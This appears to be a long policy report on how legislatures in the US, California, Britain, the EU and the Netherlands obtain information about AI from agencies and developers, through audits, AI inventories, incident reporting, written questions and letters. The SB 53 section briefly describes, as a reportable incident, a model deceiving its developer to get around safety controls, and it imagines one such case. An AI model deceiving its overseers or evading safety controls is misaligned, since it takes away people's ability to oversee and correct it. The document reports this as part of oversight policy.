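In the 2023 review that led to its 35 recommendations, GAO checked the inventories of 20 agencies. Only five gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

GAO's audit *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found more serious gaps at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS publicly reported 49 AI uses in December 2024, when its internal list had 107. The rules allow agencies to withhold some uses, so the IRS did not necessarily break them, but the public list showed fewer than half of the uses.

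The internal list was incomplete too, leaving out a contractor's AI for checking taxpayers' identities and several tools that help investigators gather online information for criminal cases. In June 2025, 62 entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status.

New uses of AI could take years to appear on the internal list. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system for spotting insiders who might be a security threat, but did not list it until June 2025. The agency had suspended its checks on the quality of entries in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is reasonable for a short-staffed office, but it makes the list less useful to anyone outside the office.

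Congress learned about these faults because two House Democrats had asked GAO to look for them. The audit took almost two years.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory until March 2026. In 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked why it had not reported uses it had already acknowledged publicly, such as detecting fraud in loan programmes, ExecutiveGov reports. GAO's *Uses and Risks for Small Business Contracting and Innovation Research* (2026) reports that SBA officials said they could not determine why earlier inventories were missing, and cited poor records and staff turnover. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general said that the SBA also needed to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

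By March 2026 the presidential order was more than five years old and the statute more than three. The duty to report was not enough by itself to produce an inventory, and Ernst's letter did not produce one quickly. The list appeared when GAO was close to publishing its review, so the audit may have prompted it. The duty still helped by giving the senator and the auditors a specific failure to point to.

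### How many agencies carried out their AI duties

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, divided two presidential orders and a 2020 statute on AI into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that officials across the government had carried out each one, and could verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent.

The study measures only what outsiders could confirm, so it may miss work that officials did but didn't publish. This matters less for the two duties that required publication. For these, the researchers searched the web addresses that agencies were supposed to use, the agencies' own sites, the government's AI site and the wider web.

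| What agencies had to publish | Agencies examined | Agencies that had published it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for regulating AI | 41 | 5 (12%) |
| An AI inventory: all agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 52 (24%) |
| An AI inventory: those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 47 (38%) |

Some agencies may not have filed inventories because they had no AI to report, and the rules did not say whether such agencies had to file. But nearly half of the agencies known to use AI had not published one. The housing department filed an inventory that listed no uses, although an earlier study for the government had found at least one.

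The missing plans matter more than the missing inventories for overseeing AI regulators. Each plan had to set out the agency's legal powers over AI, the AI-related information it collected from the businesses it regulated, and any new rules it was considering. That is close to the standing report a congressional committee would want from an AI regulator. The plans were due in May 2021, but neither Commerce nor Transportation had published one by November 2022.

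The plans that agencies did publish varied widely. The health department, which includes the FDA, listed 11 relevant statutes, more than 32 collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department used the same template and wrote "None" in every section. Lawrence and colleagues blame poor compliance on vague instructions and on shortages of expertise, staff and committed leaders.

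Agencies did better on a later task, when OMB told them to publish plans for managing their own AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), a follow-up that Ho co-wrote, found that by October 2024, 86 per cent of 35 large agencies had published a plan or a statement about whether they used AI.

The follow-up contrasts this with the earlier 12 per cent, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The earlier group of 41 included smaller regulators, and its plans dealt with the harder subject of regulating other people's AI. Many of the newer plans also lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked.

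### Crash reports for automated driving

Companies have information about their AI that a regulator cannot see, so some laws and orders require them to report it. How much a legislature learns then depends on what the regulator passes on.

NHTSA, the highway safety agency, began requiring crash reports in June 2021. Its Standing General Order covers certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver assistance systems that both steer and control speed. Companies originally had one day to make a first report of the most serious crashes. Since a revision in June 2025, they have had five days, and they report many of the less serious automated driving crashes monthly.

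NHTSA publishes the reports in a public spreadsheet that it updates regularly. The order does not require a separate report to Congress, so members have to download the spreadsheet themselves. They can learn of an individual crash within weeks or months, much faster than through an audit. But companies can ask to keep their descriptions of what happened confidential, and the data do not include how many miles each company's cars have driven, so members cannot use the data alone to work out how often a company's cars crash per mile.

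Companies can also omit facts from their reports. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could penalise the omission because the order specified what companies must report, whereas a vague reply to a general question would have been harder to penalise.

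### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act send to legislators

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that train the largest AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review, such incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. A report must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company.

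| Information | Who receives it first | When | What the Legislature gets regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised, combined report each year from January 2027 |
| Large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | No regular report |
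| Whistleblowers' reports to the state | Attorney General | When an employee files one | An anonymised report each year from 2027 |

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The office may send individual reports to the Legislature, but it must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. LexBlog notes that the attorney general's yearly report also goes to the governor.

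Suppose a model deceives its developer in February 2027 in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and the developer reports it on time. The yearly report due in January 2028 might disclose only that one case of deception occurred, without naming the company or the model. Legislators would have waited 11 months for a fact too general to act on. If the office had not finished reviewing the case by then, they might wait another year, because the report covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

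The risk summaries could be more valuable, since they concern models that may be in use only by the developer's own staff. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page about the law, describes the developers' duty to send them. Legislators who want to read them will have to ask, which brings back the problems of requesting information by letter. SB 53 also requires developers to publish documents about how they manage risk, but an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that it sets no particular standards for these documents. Two companies could therefore describe their precautions in ways that nobody can compare.

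New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must report once a year. Officials in both states should learn of an incident quickly, but neither law requires them to tell legislators promptly.

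### Late and empty reports

The California emergency office that will have to write the yearly report on AI incidents has a poor record with deadlines. State law gives it 180 days to write a report on its response to a declared disaster, according to CalMatters' *AB 2475* (2026). A California Legislature analysis of the same bill found 23 of these reports unfinished, some dating from 2017.

California keeps a public register of the reports that agencies owe. In it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the AI report's due dates next to a space for the filing date. If that space is still empty in February 2027, any legislator can see that the report is late, but the register does not impose a penalty on the office for missing the deadline.

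Federal deadlines slip too. Agencies were due to publish their 2025 inventories by 2 December, but the administration moved the date to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. OMB published the combined list in April.

Set fields show where information is missing, but they don't ensure that agencies provide it. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risks. GAO suggested that the IRS require key fields in every new entry. A form could reject a blank field, but it would still accept the Energy Department's "None". Someone independent has to compare such an answer with the agency's files to tell whether it is true, as GAO did at the IRS.

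### Definitions that agencies choose

A high-impact label means more work for an agency. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum standards for managing the risks of systems with that label or stop using them. Some agencies removed the label from entries around that time, FedScoop reported.

The Trump administration's "high-impact" label applies only when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, while the Biden administration's equivalent covered systems that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. Under the Trump standard, an official can often argue that a person made the final decision, however much that person relied on the software. Agencies placed 110 uses in the new category "presumed high-impact but determined not to be". In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category,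 according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those with Biden-era labels, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Most uses therefore kept a comparable label, but the 32 that didn't included systems that help the FBI decide which threats to look at first. An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny needs to reclassify only its most sensitive systems.

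Legislators can reduce this problem by choosing reporting triggers that require less judgement. It is easier to establish whether a crash killed someone than whether software was the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover more systems and create more paperwork, but agencies would find it harder to argue that a system is exempt.

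### Unread and repealed reports

Legislatures often keep demanding reports that have stopped being useful. Stanford researchers used AI to search 500 million words of state law and found striking growth in reporting requirements, some of them obsolete (Stanford HAI, *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape*, 2026). Writing reports that nobody reads leaves staff less time for other work, which is a real problem for an office as small as CAISSI.

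Publishing a report makes it more likely that someone will read it. A Brookings researcher found the downgraded FBI systems, and journalists asked NASA about its sudden increase. A committee can use such findings without doing the analysis itself. Outsiders can do much less with California's combined figures. They also need each entry to keep the same identifying number from year to year. Some agencies omit these numbers, so Brookings had to match uses by name and could not trace most of the list.

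A reporting duty is harder to repeal when it is in a statute. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but agencies still had to publish inventories because Congress had required them. The inventories did lose some content. The Department of Veterans Affairs published less about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses of AI than it had the year before, according to Friedler. Congress could prevent this by writing the most important fields into the law. Congress can also abolish reports itself, as it did with 128 in 1928.

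### What a law could require of CAISSI

If Congress gives CAISSI a statute, it could require a report every three months that lists each test by number, with:

- the model and its developer
- the dates when testing began and ended
- whether CAISSI finished before the model's release
- any access that the developer refused
- the result, or the legal reason for withholding it.

CAISSI could send the classified results to the chair and ranking member of each relevant committee and publish the rest. A serious finding would need its own deadline of a few days, because three months is too long to wait. Each year, the Commerce Department's inspector general could check a random sample of entries against CAISSI's files and look there for tests the report left out.

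Such a report would suit Congress better than sending the same letter every three months, because CAISSI would have to file it whichever party wanted the information. But it might make developers less willing to give CAISSI access. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting trade secrets or making testing compulsory.

The form would also go out of date. California has tried to plan for this by having its technology department review the definitions in SB 53 every year, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Members of Congress would still need letters and hearings to ask about dangers that nobody foresaw when they wrote the law.

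## How parliaments outside the United States question AI regulators

No general law required the Commerce Department to answer Zoe Lofgren's letters. British ministers and the European Commission have a duty to answer legislators of any party. If the lack of such a duty were Congress's main problem, British and European legislators should get much better information about AI than American ones do.

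### Written questions in Britain

Any member of the House of Commons can send a minister a written question, and the answer is public. The duty to reply rests on convention and a 1997 resolution of the House, and no court enforces it. Under the resolution, ministers should be as open as possible and withhold information only when releasing it would harm the public interest.

The Commons Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* gives the standard for departments as answering 85 per cent of questions on time. The deadline for an ordinary question is five working days, compared with the FBI's average of 75 days to answer an oversight letter. The deadline for a "named day" question is a date the member chooses.

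Departments often miss the standard. By November 2025 the Department for Education was answering 49 per cent of named-day questions and 64 per cent of ordinary ones on time, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Department for Education* (2026). The environment department answered 20 per cent of named-day questions on time in the 2023–24 session (Civil Service World's *Departments get better at responding to parliamentary questions on time*).

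The sanction is embarrassment. The committee's chair writes to the minister, and the Procedure Committee can also call ministers in to explain, as it did with the health minister Karin Smyth. It is hard to tell how well this works. The culture department told the chair that its performance had recovered to 88 per cent for named-day questions and 87 per cent for ordinary ones between January and April 2026, figures that Beyond the Vote also reports. But the chair's letter of complaint was dated 7 April, so most of the improvement probably came before it. The department may have expected the complaint, or it may have hired more staff.

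Questions about AI have had mixed results. On 28 January 2026, a member asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. The question went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISSI. The minister, Murray, replied almost four weeks later that no single reporting system counted all the tools (*Government Departments*, 2026).

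The same member asked how the government enforces its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences public decisions or deals directly with the public. Murray gave the useful answer that a team gets money for such a tool only after committing to publish a record.

DSIT's answers on the number of published records are harder to use. In July 2025 one of its ministers, Clark (2025, *Public Sector*), said there were "over 70". In November another, Murray (2025, *Public Sector*), said there were "over 36". Both statements could be true, because "over 36" does not rule out 70 and the July figure explicitly included the wider public sector. But a member who read both could not tell whether the register had grown. DSIT had promised to publish records by the end of that year for all the tools it had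 identified in government departments.

### What happens after a committee reports

UK House of Commons select committees investigate government departments and publish recommendations. By convention, the government replies within two months. US agencies must also respond formally to GAO's recommendations, but no similar convention covers congressional committee reports.

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied the work of seven House of Commons select committees over the period 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. *The impact of house of commons select committees*, a summary by the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the project, estimates that all select committees together made about 19,000 recommendations to central government in those years, or 1,450 a year.

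Benton and Russell found that the government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations they traced and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed. The government implemented a third of those that called for significant policy changes, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*.

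Like GAO's rate, these figures include advice that the government had already planned to follow. They can also miss some influence, because ministers may adopt a committee's idea years later without crediting it. Bates (2017) warns that such difficulties should temper any sweeping conclusion about whether the committees work.

Benton and Russell also argued that recommendations may not be the committees' main form of influence. Ministers and senior officials told them they increasingly considered how a decision would look if a committee examined it. These accounts from inside the government support the deterrence view, but interviews cannot show how many decisions changed as a result. Officials who fear a committee may also write less down, which would leave it less to find.

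The committees may have become stronger since the study ended. In 2010 the Commons began electing committee chairs and members, whose selection party managers had previously controlled.

### The Public Accounts Committee's inquiry into government AI

The Public Accounts Committee examines how departments spend money, usually by questioning senior civil servants about a report from the National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of GAO. In January 2025 it questioned officials about the government's own use of AI, and it published its report on 26 March. The inquiry therefore shows more about how a department responds to a committee than about how Britain regulates AI companies.

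The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found that old computer systems and poor data were putting the government's AI plans at risk. Of the 72 old systems that officials had ranked as the most dangerous, 21 still had no money for repairs or replacement. Departments and other public bodies had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025. The committee wanted DSIT to publish its plans for the old systems and write to the committee about transparency, both within six months.

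The government replied in June, later than the two-month convention allows. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it agreed with all 13 parts of the committee's recommendations and gave each a target date. But it did not accept the committee's six-month timetable, which would have ended in late September. The earliest target date was October, and some of the work the committee had wanted by September was not due until January 2026.

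Several of the government's own dates then slipped. On 18 May 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, wrote to give the committee new dates, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises.

| What the committee wanted | Date set in June 2025 | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure what old computer systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
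| Tracking of the money meant for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| A public explanation of how the government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| An explanation of how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | DSIT sent a letter on 11 May |
| Consideration of progress reports on AI in each organisation's annual report | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Consideration of senior posts for digital procurement experts | June 2026 | December 2026 |

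Mian blamed the delays on the time needed to find staff and reorganise offices. Even so, by December 2025 DSIT's digital service and the Treasury were monitoring departments' budgets to stop them from spending money meant for old systems on other things, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). This is close to what the committee had asked for, although the Treasury has its own reasons to monitor such money.

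The skills recommendation shows how a department can finish a task without solving the problem. The committee had asked for a letter, so DSIT treated the recommendation as complete once it sent one. DSIT said it wanted digital specialists to make up 10 per cent of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5 per cent. Beyond the Vote quotes its concession that its digital service does not control whom other departments hire.

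The chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote back in mid-June to ask for more information. Mian (2026) admitted in a reply of 14 July, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts". So the government had set a target for specialists without knowing how many AI experts it would need. It took a second letter to get this useful detail. The second reply took four weeks, which is fast by American standards.

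This persistence is one of the British system's strengths. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) shows that in December 2025 the government was still reporting on what it had done about the committee's recommendations from the 2017–19 session. But officials write these updates themselves, and the committee does not always believe them. In June 2026 it complained that the government had marked several recommendations on technology suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

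### The European Parliament and the AI Office

The European Union is a closer comparison because it has an AI regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as Claude (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

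The EU's treaties oblige the Commission to answer questions from members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Parliament's rules give the Commission three weeks to answer a priority question and six weeks to answer any other. If the answer is late, a parliamentary committee can put the question on its agenda.

In spring 2026 the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked how many officials were working on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. The Commission had spent weeks trying to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was reportedly very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 1 June a spokesman said that Anthropic was now offering access (The Star's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos* (2026)).

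Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, answered Müller shortly afterwards. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that she said the office had more than 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that once the office's powers took effect in August, companies would have to answer its requests and give it access to models where necessary.

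Little of this was new. The European Commission's public web page *European AI Office* already put the office's staff at more than 125. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a spokesman had already said the Commission would use its August powers to get access to Mythos if it needed to. The size of the safety unit was the useful part, because MEPs could compare the unit with the companies it was about to police. But Müller had asked about capacity, and a headcount does not show whether 40 people can test a model like Mythos properly. A list of the tests they had already run would have been a better answer.

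Other replies have been slow as well as incomplete. On 18 November 2024 the German MEPs Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn asked the Commission what counts as an "AI system" under the Act. The answer had only just arrived when Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025) reported on 9 March that it left many questions open. The Act's first bans had by then been in force for about a month, so companies had to obey them before the MEPs learned how the Commission defined the systems covered.

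An MEP who gets a poor answer can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One MEP complained about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which seemed to exempt developers in some cases from the AI Act's duty to keep information on energy use up to date. The Commission had replied that it could only judge the code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position at a meeting by 20 March 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She can make the Commission defend its answer in more detail but cannot force it to change the answer.

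The AI Office has much stronger powers over companies than Parliament has over the AI Office. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the office incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while a commissioner who gives an MEP an incomplete answer faces no fine. By October the office had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their laboratories, which Euronews covered in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). MEPs who want to read the companies' answers will have to ask the Commission, which must protect trade secrets.

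### What the Dutch register missed

The Netherlands has a public Algorithm Register, much like the US inventories of AI uses. The national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, tested it by asking 70 government organisations directly which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied, according to the full Dutch text of its report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*.

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), government organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use at the time and 167 were experiments. Only 5 per cent, or about 22, were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks. The auditors also noticed that organisations had a reason to classify their systems as low risk, because this spares them the stricter rules.

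DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that organisations did not have to register every system, so the 5 per cent figure makes the register look slightly worse than it was. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only about 18 per cent of those 120.

The audit had gaps too. It left out military and intelligence systems, and employees' casual use of chatbots such as ChatGPT (NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024)). The auditors interviewed 11 organisations in depth but otherwise relied on what each one reported, so they would have missed any system an organisation forgot or preferred not to mention.

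In August 2025, ten months after the audit, the Dutch cabinet told parliament that registration was still insufficient and that this left high-risk uses without adequate oversight. Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) shows that the cabinet was responding to a report from the data protection authority. The cabinet might have made the same admission without the audit, but the audit had already given parliament a figure it could use to hold the cabinet to account.

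### Why prompt answers can be empty

Britain and the EU do better than the United States on the first test of a request, whether the agency answers, but their advantage is smaller on the other tests.

| Request | Duty to reply | Deadline | Quality of the AI replies above | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British written question | Convention and a Commons resolution | Five working days, or a named day | Good on how the register works, poor on numbers | The Procedure Committee can call in the minister |
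| British committee report | Convention | Two months | Detailed, but several promised dates slipped | More letters and hearings |
| Question to the European Commission | Treaty | Three or six weeks | Some new facts, main question left open | A committee's agenda, or a complaint to the Ombudsman |
| US ranking member's letter | None | Whatever the letter requests | Lofgren reported no formal replies on any subject | None that the ranking member can impose alone |

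The British standard measures only whether an answer is on time. Suppose a department receives 100 questions, and 20 of them need figures that take three weeks to collect from other departments. If it collects the figures, it answers 80 per cent on time, misses the standard and gets a complaint from the Procedure Committee. It can instead answer all 100 on time by telling the members who asked those 20 questions that nobody holds the figures centrally.

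In November 2025 a member asked how many named-day questions the government had answered late. The Leader of the House replied within six days that the government did not hold the information (Campbell 2025, *Written Questions*). The answer was on time and may well have been true. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign, but there is no penalty for a truthful answer that gives no information. The Procedure Committee has raised concerns about the quality of answers, which is much harder to measure than lateness.

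Such answers are sometimes useful. When a minister admits that nobody counts the government's AI tools, Parliament can ask the government to start counting them. But a duty to reply covers only what officials already know. The Dutch auditors got their total because they went to 70 organisations and had it compiled.

### Why governing majorities press less hard

In a parliamentary system, the government usually holds office because its party or coalition has a majority in parliament. Most seats on a committee therefore go to members whose party would suffer if an inquiry uncovered something bad, and some of them hope to become ministers. In the United States, the president's opponents can win control of a chamber, as they have for 2027, but a British government with a majority does not face a House of Commons controlled by its opponents.

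The Public Accounts Committee avoids part of this problem. When it reported on AI, nine of its 16 members belonged to the governing Labour Party, but its chair was a Conservative, because by convention the post goes to the opposition. The committee also focuses on whether departments spend money well. Labour members can agree that the government should replace old computers without attacking their party's leaders. They might find it harder to back an inquiry into whether ministers had let a company release a dangerous model.

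Written questions help the opposition more, because the majority cannot stop a member from asking one. But an opposition member who gets an empty answer usually needs votes from the governing party to do anything stronger than ask again.

The Commission does not depend on a fixed majority in the European Parliament, and MEPs close to its leaders do press it for answers. Voss, who waited months for a definition of AI, belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Parliament's strongest sanction is a vote of censure, which needs two-thirds of the votes cast and removes the entire Commission. MEPs are very unlikely to use it over a commissioner's vague answer about the AI Office's ability to test models.

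## How late the information arrives: two cases and a calculation

Two American cases have enough recorded dates to show how long information about AI takes to reach a legislature and where the delays occur. In the first, federal investigators used a commercial app to search for people's faces. In the second, the Trump administration wrote rules in 2026 for testing advanced AI models and kept them secret.

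### Federal searches with Clearview AI

The start-up Clearview AI copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites. An investigator could upload a stranger's picture to its app and get other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Kashmir Hill revealed the app on 18 January 2020 in the *New York Times* article *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, and reported that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were among those trying it. Five days later Senator Edward Markey wrote to Clearview to ask which law enforcement agencies it dealt with.

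Congress waited much longer for a thorough account of how the government was using facial recognition. GAO published one, *Facial Recognition Technology*, at the end of June 2021, more than 17 months after Hill's article. GAO had surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned or used facial recognition systems, and ten had used Clearview at some point between April 2018 and March 2020.

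Of the 14 agencies that had used facial recognition in criminal investigations, 13 did not keep track of which outside systems their employees used. Officials at one agency first told GAO that their staff used no such systems, then polled the staff and learned of more than 1,000 searches. If a senator had written to that agency in 2020, it could have promptly sent a false answer that its officials believed.

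GAO told the 13 agencies to start keeping track and to assess the risks. Two years later, *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies in DHS and the Justice Department. They had run about 60,000 searches on commercial services before requiring any training. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff with access to one service had completed the bureau's course. By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training.

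DHS issued a department-wide directive on facial recognition that September, within two weeks of GAO's second report and almost 44 months after Hill's article. It required testing of the systems and barred officers from treating a match as the sole basis for law enforcement action. A department can't write such a directive in two weeks, so the published report did not start the work, though DHS had seen GAO's draft before then. The 2021 report, the press coverage and pressure from civil liberties groups may all have contributed.

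The first review covered Clearview searches up to March 2020 and was released 15 months later. The second counted searches up to March 2022 and came out more than 17 months later.

### A framework that AI companies saw first

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks companies to voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Classified tests would determine which models the arrangement covers, and officials had until 1 August to write a framework setting out the details.

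Some of the companies knew about the plans well before Congress did. In October two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, sent the administration a letter with an account they had pieced together from press reports. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese news article by 李, reports that the senators described a draft from May that would have made companies submit to a 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model that it judged too dangerous. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the scheme voluntary. It later cut the review period from 90 days to 30, after the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly complained to Trump.

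If that account is right, the companies were commenting on drafts more than four months before the two senators asked to see them.

The finished framework followed the same order. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met the deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The next day, the White House met AI companies to discuss the framework, according to Fortune (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that by September the large developers had read it, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. A coalition of outside groups asked the president to publish the framework but accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

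### Eighteen days in June

While officials were still writing the framework, the Commerce Department restricted two models directly. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates. On 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce allowed a set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

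This decision affected users all over the world, so nobody needed an audit to notice it. Even so, the five Democratic senators did not send their letter until 3 August, 52 days after the order and 34 days after Commerce withdrew it. They asked nine questions, including which legal powers the administration was relying on, who decides whether a model is dangerous, and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

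Their letter could no longer affect the June restrictions. It could still affect the next ones, because Commerce might use the same power again.

### Whether anyone answered the letters

Warren and Blumenthal wrote to the Treasury on 28 September about the secret testing scheme. In the first week of October, they sent their longer letter to several officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. This time they asked for earlier drafts, records of meetings with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had reportedly sent to the industry. They set a deadline of 19 October. No reply to these letters or to the August one is publicly known, though the administration may have answered in private, and some of the information may be classified.

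*Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Todd Young sent a letter that autumn asking for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers. On 13 October Cantwell and Rounds sent the administration a letter with advice on AI safety. Neither letter was mainly a demand for records, so counting them as unanswered questions would exaggerate the administration's silence.

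Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that brings lawsuits over the use of executive power, got further than the senators are known to have done. It requested the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026) and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished by the speed but found that the pages revealed very little.

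The main refusal came on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small website, describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld that document as classified, protected by another statute and part of its internal deliberations.

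So 84 days after its request, Protect Democracy had the title, date and length of the framework, but none of its text. It got even this much only because it had a right to sue, which the senators do not have when an agency ignores their letters. The Freedom of Information Act says that its exemptions do not justify withholding information from Congress, but the Justice Department takes "Congress" to mean its chambers and committees, so that clause would probably not help individual senators.

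### CAISSI's new managers

The change at CAISSI took longest to become public. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, including a senior Commerce official's statement that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about April.

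The Associated Press followed with a report on 8 November. Two former officials told it that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both accounts rest on anonymous officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

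In August, about two months after the centre reportedly stopped publishing its reports, members of Congress began asking why. But an official could have answered truthfully without mentioning that White House officials had been invited to help run the centre. Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Kratsios in October about CAISSI's need for money and expertise, only a day after The Information reported Kratsios's role there.

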